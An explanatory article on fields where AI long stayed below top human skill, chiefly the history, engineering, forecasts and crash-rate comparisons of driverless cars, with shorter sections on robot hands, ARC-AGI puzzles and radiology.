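# Domains where AI stalled below top human skill for years

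## What does it mean for AI to stall below top human skill?

In some fields, AI programs went from losing against professionals to beating the best of them within a couple of years. In others, they stayed below skilled people, or even ordinary adults, for years after experts expected them to catch up. Progress was especially slow in driving, handling objects with robot hands, solving small visual puzzles that depend on an unfamiliar rule, and reading medical images. These fields matter beyond their own industries because forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capability grows far faster than before, often assume that machines pass through the human level quickly.

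The human skill range for a task runs from beginners to the best people in the world. In chess ratings, that is about 800 to about 2800. The research group AI Impacts estimates in *The range of human intelligence* that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to the top.

AI took more than thirty years to cross the range from beginner to top human skill in the board game Go, although Go is the usual example of a fast crossing. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and says programs reached beginner level by 1987 at the latest. By 2011 the best programs played like strong amateurs. Only the last stretch was fast. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on even terms, and by May 2017 it had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world.

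People disagree about how wide the range of human skill is compared with everything below it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the view that all humans sit in a narrow band on the scale of possible minds, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. People who argue this way sometimes add that an AI that reaches the bottom of the band should pass the top soon afterwards. AI Impacts counters that checkers programs took about forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class, and backgammon programs took about twenty. Its *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* adds driving and machine translation as fields where progress through the range looked gradual. This evidence is limited because most of it comes from board games, as AI Impacts admits. Progress in image recognition was much faster. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research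 project, the winning program in the 2010 ImageNet contest (sorting photographs into 1,000 categories) got 28% wrong, against a reported 5.1% for people, and a Microsoft system reached 4.94% in February 2015.

It was fairly normal for AI to take decades to reach top human skill, at least in games, so slow progress alone does not make a field unusual. Progress counts as stalled only if people had good reason to expect AI to reach that level quickly.

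### Dating a stall

A stall is a period of years in which AI stays below a stated human level on a task, despite sustained effort and expectations that it would soon reach that level. The stall begins with the first credible demonstration or forecast of human-level performance and ends when systems reach that level under ordinary conditions.

A credible forecast should at least rest on working systems in the field concerned. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. If that prediction counted, every field that machines had not mastered by 1985 would have been in a stall, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

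"Ordinary conditions" is harder to apply, because most measurements come from tests. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, gives robots a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 12% on household tasks. The two figures cover different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much performance falls outside simulation. Still, dating human-level manipulation from the simulated score would place it years too early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that has built its own scales for comparing AI with human skills, notes that even AI researchers are unsure how benchmark results relate to work in real situations.

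The same AI model can score differently depending on how it is tested. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of a puzzle benchmark in which the solver must infer unfamiliar rules, consists of small games with no instructions. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in ordinary testing. It scored 95.35% in their own harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happens in the game.

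A few months later the same thing happened with a stronger model on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard harness. The higher score is probably the fairer one for deciding whether a stall has ended, because the people who set the human standard did not have to play from notes alone.

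AI can stall in two ways. In a capability stall, systems cannot do the task at the required level under ordinary conditions. In a deployment stall, they can, but law, liability, cost, trust or workflow keeps people from using them.

### Which human?

The date a stall ends can shift by decades depending on whether AI is compared with an ordinary person, a trained professional or the best in the world. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that a program for limit hold 'em (a form of poker with fixed bet sizes) played better than the average person in 1997, and that an unbeatable one arrived eighteen years later, in 2015. The 1997 date is uncertain because developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, and nobody has good figures for how they would have done against casual players.

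Self-driving cars are usually compared with ordinary drivers by crashes per mile. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers as well as careful ones, so a car that beats it may or may not be safer than a careful professional. Nobody ranks drivers for safety the way chess federations rank players, so there is no agreed best driver to compare a car with.

ARC-AGI uses ordinary people too. Before launching the third version, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed the level. Excluding people who gave up makes this median slightly harder to beat. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, in the harness that preserves its reasoning. The median doesn't show how the model would compare with the fastest human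 players.

Researchers judge robot hands against different levels of human skill. Nearly any adult can do most of the household tasks that researchers try, such as clearing a table. The OECD sets the top of its five-level manipulation scale higher, at a skilled human working under strict time limits. In mid-2025 it placed the best robots at level 2, which means picking up toy blocks and putting them in a container, or handling materials in a controlled factory. Unloading a dishwasher is level 4. The assessment drew on 11 benchmark tasks, but the OECD found no benchmark that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively, so a robot that reached those levels would have had few standard ways to demonstrate it.

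In radiology, AI is compared with trained radiologists, because people without training can understand little of a chest scan. This is the most demanding of the four comparisons, and under it a system can be far better than nearly everyone alive and still count as stalled.

### How the machines learn

All four fields rely heavily on machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples or practice instead of rules a programmer wrote. The program is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers to improve the output.

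In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of people. For example, it receives what a driver saw and learns to produce the steering that the driver chose. For robots, the recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs every movement. Nobody has to define success, which is convenient for a job like folding a shirt. However, a small mistake can put the system in a situation that no demonstrator recorded, where it has nothing to copy.

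In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a score instead of from human demonstrations. It tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. Because it does not copy anyone, it can become better than any person. Grace notes that the October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Learning this way takes an enormous number of attempts, and most of the early ones are bad.

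Unlike a bad move in a board game, a mistake on a motorway can do real damage, so AI systems practise in a simulator, a software copy of the task where they can make attempts quickly without breaking anything. A simulator can reproduce Go perfectly because the game consists entirely of its rules. It can only approximate a wet road or a crumpled towel, so habits that work in simulation may fail in the real world.

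A foundation model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data, for instance much of the text and images on the internet, and then use or adapt for many tasks. Robotics companies now train their own foundation models, partly on recordings from many kinds of robot.

### Moravec's paradox

Well before these methods worked, researchers had noticed that computers did well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy. The standard statement of this comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), who wrote in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give one "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks said similar things in the same decade, but the observation is known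 as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving seeing and moving for something like a billion years, so people do both very well and almost entirely unconsciously. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to refine it. People think long division is harder than picking up a cup because only the division feels like work. For an engineer who has to build both abilities from nothing, picking up the cup is harder, because the difficulty of copying a skill should grow roughly with the time it has been evolving. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and guessed that the old sensory and motor structures may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part of the mind.

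In a less familiar passage of the book, Moravec suggests that a novice can get by on conscious thought alone, while a master has found some way to hand the problem to the brain's older, stronger machinery by turning it into something like a sensory intuition. If so, the range of human skill from beginner to expert could be wide even in a young profession. For example, a radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance is using a visual system that is hundreds of millions of years old, though it did not evolve for reading X-rays.

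Driving and robot hands fit the paradox well, but the visual puzzles fit it only in part, because they require working out abstract rules as well as seeing. However, it is easy to explain a field's results by evolution after they are known. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers thought worth working on, and that it does little to predict what machines will find hard.

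### The four cases in December 2026

Some of the start dates below are judgement calls. Driving has a clear one in a contest, and radiology has one in a famous forecast. It is harder to say when anyone had grounds for optimism about robot hands. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that twenty years of work had covered less than one percent of the distance to human-level grasping, and reports an impression that nobody expected normal human ability soon. The table therefore dates that stall from a later OpenAI demonstration. The puzzles fit the definition least well, because no one had promised to solve them, and their stall can only be dated from their publication.

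They are also the field where the stall ended most abruptly. Zeng and colleagues record that the best verified model score on the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's winning 2026 system ran offline on hidden puzzles and took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

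| Field | Start of the stall | Human bar | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2007, when driverless cars finished a US defence agency's contest in mock city traffic | Ordinary drivers | Over in the areas where driverless taxis operate, continuing elsewhere |
| Robot hands | 2018, when an OpenAI robot hand learned to turn a block in its fingers | Ordinary adults for household tasks, skilled workers at the top of the OECD scale | Continuing |
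| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 2019, when the first version came out | Ordinary people | Over: 2024 for version 1, 2026 for versions 2 and 3 |
| Medical images | 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five years | Trained radiologists | Over for some narrow reading tasks; radiologists still do the job as a whole |

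## Why did driverless cars take so long after the first demonstrations?

A car steered itself across the United States in 1995, but the general public could not hail a car with an empty driver's seat until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. The early demonstrations left out much of what makes driving hard, such as people stepping into the road, and usually had a person on hand to handle anything the software could not.

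### From the motorway to a mock city

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich. In 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University took a minivan, Navlab 5, from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A program steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2%), using a camera to follow lane markings and other features of the road. The researchers steered the other 52 miles and worked the accelerator and brake the whole way.

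DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, then organised three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, no entrant finished the roughly 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. The third race, in November 2007, took place in mock city traffic on a closed air force base in California. The cars had to obey traffic law, take turns at junctions and park, among other robots and about fifty human-driven cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course.

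The 2007 race is a better starting point for the stall than the 1995 drive. Navlab could follow a lane, which is one part of driving, while the 2007 finalists had a rough version of every part. An observer could reasonably have thought that they only needed refinement.

In 2009 Google hired leading figures from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. It asked them to build cars that could drive 100,000 miles on public roads and complete ten chosen 100-mile routes without a person taking over. They met both targets by the end of 2010, but the project took another ten years to open a service. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and a year later it began tests near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

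### What a demonstration leaves out

The people running a demonstration can choose the roads and control many of the conditions. Two hours before the 2005 race, DARPA gave each team a file of nearly 3,000 GPS points, with the track's width and speed limits, so no car had to work out where the road went. If one robot caught up with another, officials could pause the slower one by radio. The 2007 course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Google's team could pick a good day for each of its ten routes, and when an attempt failed, it could fix the fault and try again.

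A safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over, removes much of the remaining difficulty. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the software doesn't have to handle it because the safety driver can. Brooks noted in May 2019 that Uber was aiming for one intervention every 13 miles and falling well short. A car that needs help that often can still give a journalist a smooth ten-minute ride, but it is far from ready to drive with no one inside.

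Driverless cars also had to be much more reliable to run a large service than to complete a demonstration. A car that meets something it cannot handle once in 10,000 miles would complete a 100-mile demonstration 99 times out of 100. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. At one failure per 10,000 miles, they would have failed more than 3,000 times.

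Brooks proposed that a driverless taxi must have no safety driver, take paying members of the public to destinations they choose, and run on regular streets among human drivers. Waymo's Phoenix trial did not qualify in 2019, since only 400 approved people could use it. *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo was offering rides in 14 US cities by 1 September 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas for the same date.

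Driverless services still open in stages in each new city. Metzger (2026), in *No-mo drivers*, reported in July that Waymo's cars in Denver would drive without human supervisors within weeks, ten months after the company arrived there. Public rides began in September for selected app users, with others to be added on a rolling basis (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). San Diego and Tampa started on the same day as Denver, and on 14 October Waymo announced that anyone there could now hail a car (*From the road*, 2026). The timing also depended partly on regulators. California approved the San Diego service only in mid-August (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

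The service still has limits. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard also counts 161,824 times that remote staff helped a car in California that summer, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Needing help that often would rule out a service if the help had to come from someone in the car. It is tolerable because one remote worker can look after many cars and most of the stops are presumably not urgent.

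### How a driverless car works

Engineers traditionally divide the job into steps and build a separate program for each.

The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and detail, which lets the car read signs and traffic lights, but they do not measure distance directly. Radar uses radio waves and measures speed well, even in fog. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by the delay and divided by two, so an echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. Many thousands of pulses make a three-dimensional picture.

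Next the car works out where it is. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. Waymo therefore drives through a city beforehand and builds a detailed map of kerbs, lanes, signs and lights. The car compares its lidar readings with this map to find its position to within about ten centimetres. The map also saves work later by showing where to look for traffic lights.

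The recognition software then groups the sensor readings into objects, labels each one (car, cyclist, pedestrian, traffic cone) and tracks it. A prediction program estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning program compares possible paths for the driverless car, scores them for safety, legality, comfort and progress, and picks the best. It repeats this many times a second, and a controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

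Recognition held progress back more than detecting objects or locating the car. By 2007 the best teams could sense solid objects with lidar and locate their cars well enough to finish the DARPA Urban Challenge. Recognition was much worse because programmers had to describe by hand what a pedestrian looks like. It improved quickly after 2012, when neural networks became good at labelling photographs.

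Predicting what other road users would do, and planning around them, probably caused the longest delay. If ten road users each have three plausible paths, there are 59,049 possible combinations. The paths also depend on one another, since a driver may let the car merge if it edges forward but not if it waits. A planner that avoids every conceivable collision will wait indefinitely at a busy junction, but one that assumes others will give way will sometimes be wrong. The desert races and motorway driving had done little to test prediction and planning of this kind.

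A weakness in one step also affects the next. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, enough time to stop. The software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was there to intervene in such situations, had been looking at a phone.

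### Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main American rival until October 2023. It opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and in August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath. An engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the accident concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

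Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, but here it was the wrong response to a very unusual event that the software had misinterpreted, and no safety driver was there to override it. Developers can ignore such a case in a demonstration because it will almost certainly not come up.

Cruise might have survived the technical failure alone. California's motor vehicle department suspended its permits on 24 October, partly because, the department said, Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. The department also said Cruise had not initially shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this, but stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

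Cruise's cars also needed frequent remote help, even with no one in the driver's seat. Vogt said in November 2023 that they used remote assistance about every four to five miles. That is about forty times as often as Waymo's cars used it in California in 2026, although the two companies may count assistance differently.

### Learned driving

The alternative to a chain of separate programs is end-to-end driving, in which a single network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and speed. Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer from camera images in the late 1980s, and engineers at the chip maker Nvidia did the same with a much larger one in 2016.

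A single network is attractive because each hand-over between separate programs loses information. A recognition program may pass on that a pedestrian is two metres from the kerb but not that the person is looking at a phone. A single network can learn to use such details even if no programmer thought of them, and more recordings should improve all its parts together.

Early versions failed because small mistakes compound in imitation learning. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a network errs with probability ε at each step, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow as εT² instead of εT, because one early mistake may cause more errors for the rest of the trip. Waymo's engineers ran into this problem in 2018 with a network that had learned from 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving. Imitation was not enough even though other programs handled recognition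 for the network. It did better after the engineers added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, along with penalties for collisions.

Tesla made the biggest public bet on end-to-end driving. In early 2024 it released a version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, in which a neural network replaced hand-written code that its chief executive, Elon Musk, put at more than 300,000 lines. Waymo has also moved to large networks that it trains as a whole, but it keeps intermediate outputs such as tracked objects, so that engineers and other programs can check them. When a single network brakes for no visible reason, it is hard to find out why. Driving networks also have to react within a fraction of a second on a computer that fits in the car, so developers can't make them bigger as freely as chatbot makers can.

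Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 with separate programs for recognition, prediction and planning, many of them learned, so end-to-end driving did not end the stall there. It may have helped with the later spread to other cities, because a network can learn local driving habits from local recordings, without the new rules that a hand-written planner would need.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

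Waymo's latest cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. Tesla relies on cameras. It stopped fitting radar to its main models in 2021, and Musk said in 2019 that any company relying on lidar was doomed.

The argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes, and roads, signs and brake lights suit a driver who can see. Images must therefore contain the information a car needs, and the car lacks the intelligence to interpret them. Cameras are also cheap. The type of rooftop lidar that many teams used in 2007 cost about $75,000, while Tesla could put cameras in every car it sold and collect recordings from its customers. Musk adds that extra sensors can disagree, and the software then has to choose which one to use.

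Supporters of using several kinds of sensor reply that disagreement between them is useful because it shows that something is wrong. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle only once in a million. They are not fully independent, since heavy rain affects both sensors, but low sun blinds a camera and mostly doesn't affect lidar. Lidar has also become far cheaper, which weakens the price argument against it. And human drivers rely on more than their eyes, including years of experience of how the world behaves.

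Tesla's results now allow a rough test. Tesla removed the safety monitors from its taxis on 22 January 2026, according to the blog Motorhead, which is critical of the company (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Tesla reports unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston from April (*TSLA Q1 2026 Update*, 2026). The driverless fleet then grew quickly from a small base, and had driven 380,000 miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September.

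On 3 September Tesla also began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the US vehicle safety regulator began examining how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Tesla's robotaxi record is mixed. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that Tesla's head of AI spoke in July of "zero notable incidents". Motorhead used filings with the regulator to count 24 driverless crashes from May to September, one of which put someone in hospital. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives eight crashes for the Cybercab in its first two months. That total sounds worse than it is, because *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the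 Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that four of the eight happened in driverless operation at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened in tests with a driver.

Tesla's use of remote drivers matters more for judging whether its cars can drive themselves. Waymo's remote staff advise a car, which keeps driving itself. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering a Tesla, three of them since the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not proceed on its own. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox since 2021 include no crash in which a remote operator was steering.

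A car with only cameras can carry passengers with no one else on board, which many critics had doubted. It is much less clear that it can do so as well as a car with lidar. Waymo drove about 17 times as far in California in one quarter as Tesla's driverless fleet had driven in total. A late-October expansion also gave Waymo nearly 250 square miles of new territory, about the size of Tesla's whole Houston zone (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But the companies differ in too many ways to attribute Waymo's lead to its sensors. Waymo has worked on driverless taxis since 2009, maps its cities in detail and introduces service slowly.

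### Forecasts and bets

Brooks cites a list of Musk's promises that the journalist Victor Luckerson compiled in 2019, and Musk's later promises follow the same pattern. According to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of a Tesla earnings call, Musk expected service in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports the target Tesla set the following January. Other companies also missed their targets by years.

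| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in one city in 2020 |
| 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy by 2017 | Tesla's first rides without a safety monitor came in January 2026 |
| 2016 | Ford: taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
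| 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis within a few years, enough for a million rides a day | About 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| 2019 | Musk: a million Teslas on the road in 2020 that need no attention from a driver | None |
| October 2025 | Musk: eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of the year | Safety monitors stayed in the cars until January 2026 |
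| January 2026 | Tesla: seven metropolitan areas by the end of June | Dallas and Houston opened in April, and an analyst put the fleet "in the dozens" in July |

Sceptics did better over the short term. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. He also expected driverless cars to need modified roads, but Waymo's cars run on ordinary ones.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. By 2019 he was talking about 30 to 50 years to phase the cars in everywhere, though he still expected small deployments within five years. The Phoenix service opened in 2020.

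Early in 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone disagreed, so Christiano made about a dozen similar bets. Christiano estimated the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. At the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified. San Francisco was close, but riders there still had to get through a waiting list.

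Christiano lost the bets, which rested on 10 to 20 hours of reading and a general belief that seven years is a long time and that people make too much of current limitations. Given the same evidence, Christiano would now put the odds at 30 to 40%. An estimate of 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and the law were far enough along that the timing of the tenth city depended partly on luck. The pandemic, for instance, had set back the whole taxi business. Christiano had underrated the distance between a pretty good system and one that is good enough to use, which is hard to judge from outside the field.

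Christiano also rejects the usual story that everyone was wildly optimistic. Most people in technology whom Christiano asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Christiano attributes the impression of general optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. The table above does not entirely fit this explanation, since Ford, General Motors and Google all gave dates. But a company that is raising money or hiring engineers has reasons to name an early date whatever its staff believe, so engineers' private opinions may be better evidence of what the field expected.

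In July 2023 Christiano gave a new median forecast that people would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest US cities in two and a half years, or around the beginning of 2026. Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026, which suggests the forecast was off by months at most. For a stricter version, in which the cars could also handle more than half of the commutes in each city, the median was three and a half years, or about January 2027.

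## Do driverless cars now drive better than people?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. It is less certain that they drive better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody has good figures for how often such people crash. Almost all the evidence is about Waymo. Other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive without a human, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

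### How Waymo compares its cars with people

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) through January 2025.

The researchers calculated a human crash rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless service was not using. Because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, they weighted each district's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's driving done there.

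The researchers counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as badly as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the human rate of crashes per mile.

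The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, the federal regulator. These reports cover every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, whoever was at fault.

The researchers then sorted Waymo's and human drivers' crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Waymo also had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and fewer involving only one vehicle, all by more than chance would explain. No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

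### The figures through June 2026

Waymo updates the comparison on its safety page. By June 2026 it covered 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
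| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Multiplying each crash rate by the distance driven gives the number of crashes. Average human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over those miles (3.77 × 271.3). Waymo had 182 (0.67 × 271.3), or 841 fewer. The published figures imply about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death for human drivers and three for Waymo.

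Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88) were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies. The driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

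Waymo's advantage has held up as its mileage has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.14 million miles, using a somewhat simpler benchmark.

### Is the comparison fair?

People don't report about half of all crashes, or about a third of those with injuries, while driverless car companies have had to report even tiny bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A raw count would therefore make human drivers look safer by comparison. To correct for this, Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbags, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Its advantage doesn't depend on that assumption. Without it, the human benchmark drops from 3.77 to about 2.56,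 and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. IIHS had not been especially optimistic about driverless cars. Its researchers had studied more than 5,000 crashes and concluded that the technology would not eliminate every kind of driver error (Claims Journal, 2020).

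Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Including every "maybe" made the test harder for Waymo. The result for cyclists was inconclusive because it rested on three crashes.

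The human crash rate depends heavily on which area researchers include. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. They compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo worked mostly in the city itself. Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and puts San Francisco's human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the IIHS figure of 1.27. Under-reporting accounts for only a small part of that difference. Waymo's method is probably closer to the truth, since dense streets are more dangerous, but a fivefold gap is a good reason not to take any single percentage too literally. Even against the lower figure, Waymo's cars had about three quarters fewer injury crashes.

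Both comparisons apply only to the mapped areas where Waymo operates. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of the five areas gets much snow, and even Waymo's newest figures exclude freeways. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with people driving in the same places. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would do on an icy country road. Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to new cities or other companies.

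Waymo's own researchers wrote the peer-reviewed studies of its cars, which is a reason for caution. The company answers that outsiders can repeat the calculation because it publishes its mileage and the identifying number of every crash. The IIHS study is more reassuring but not fully independent, because it also relies on Waymo's mileage and on the operators' descriptions of their crashes, which can mislead. When Jang had a language model classify crashes from the descriptions, it identified only 7 of the 26 in which damage records showed that the automated car had done the hitting.

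Insurance claims provide a partial check, because the people who file them want money from Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

Empty cars complicate the comparison, because a driverless taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to get hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, but they cannot account for the lower number of crashes. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as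 injury crashes.

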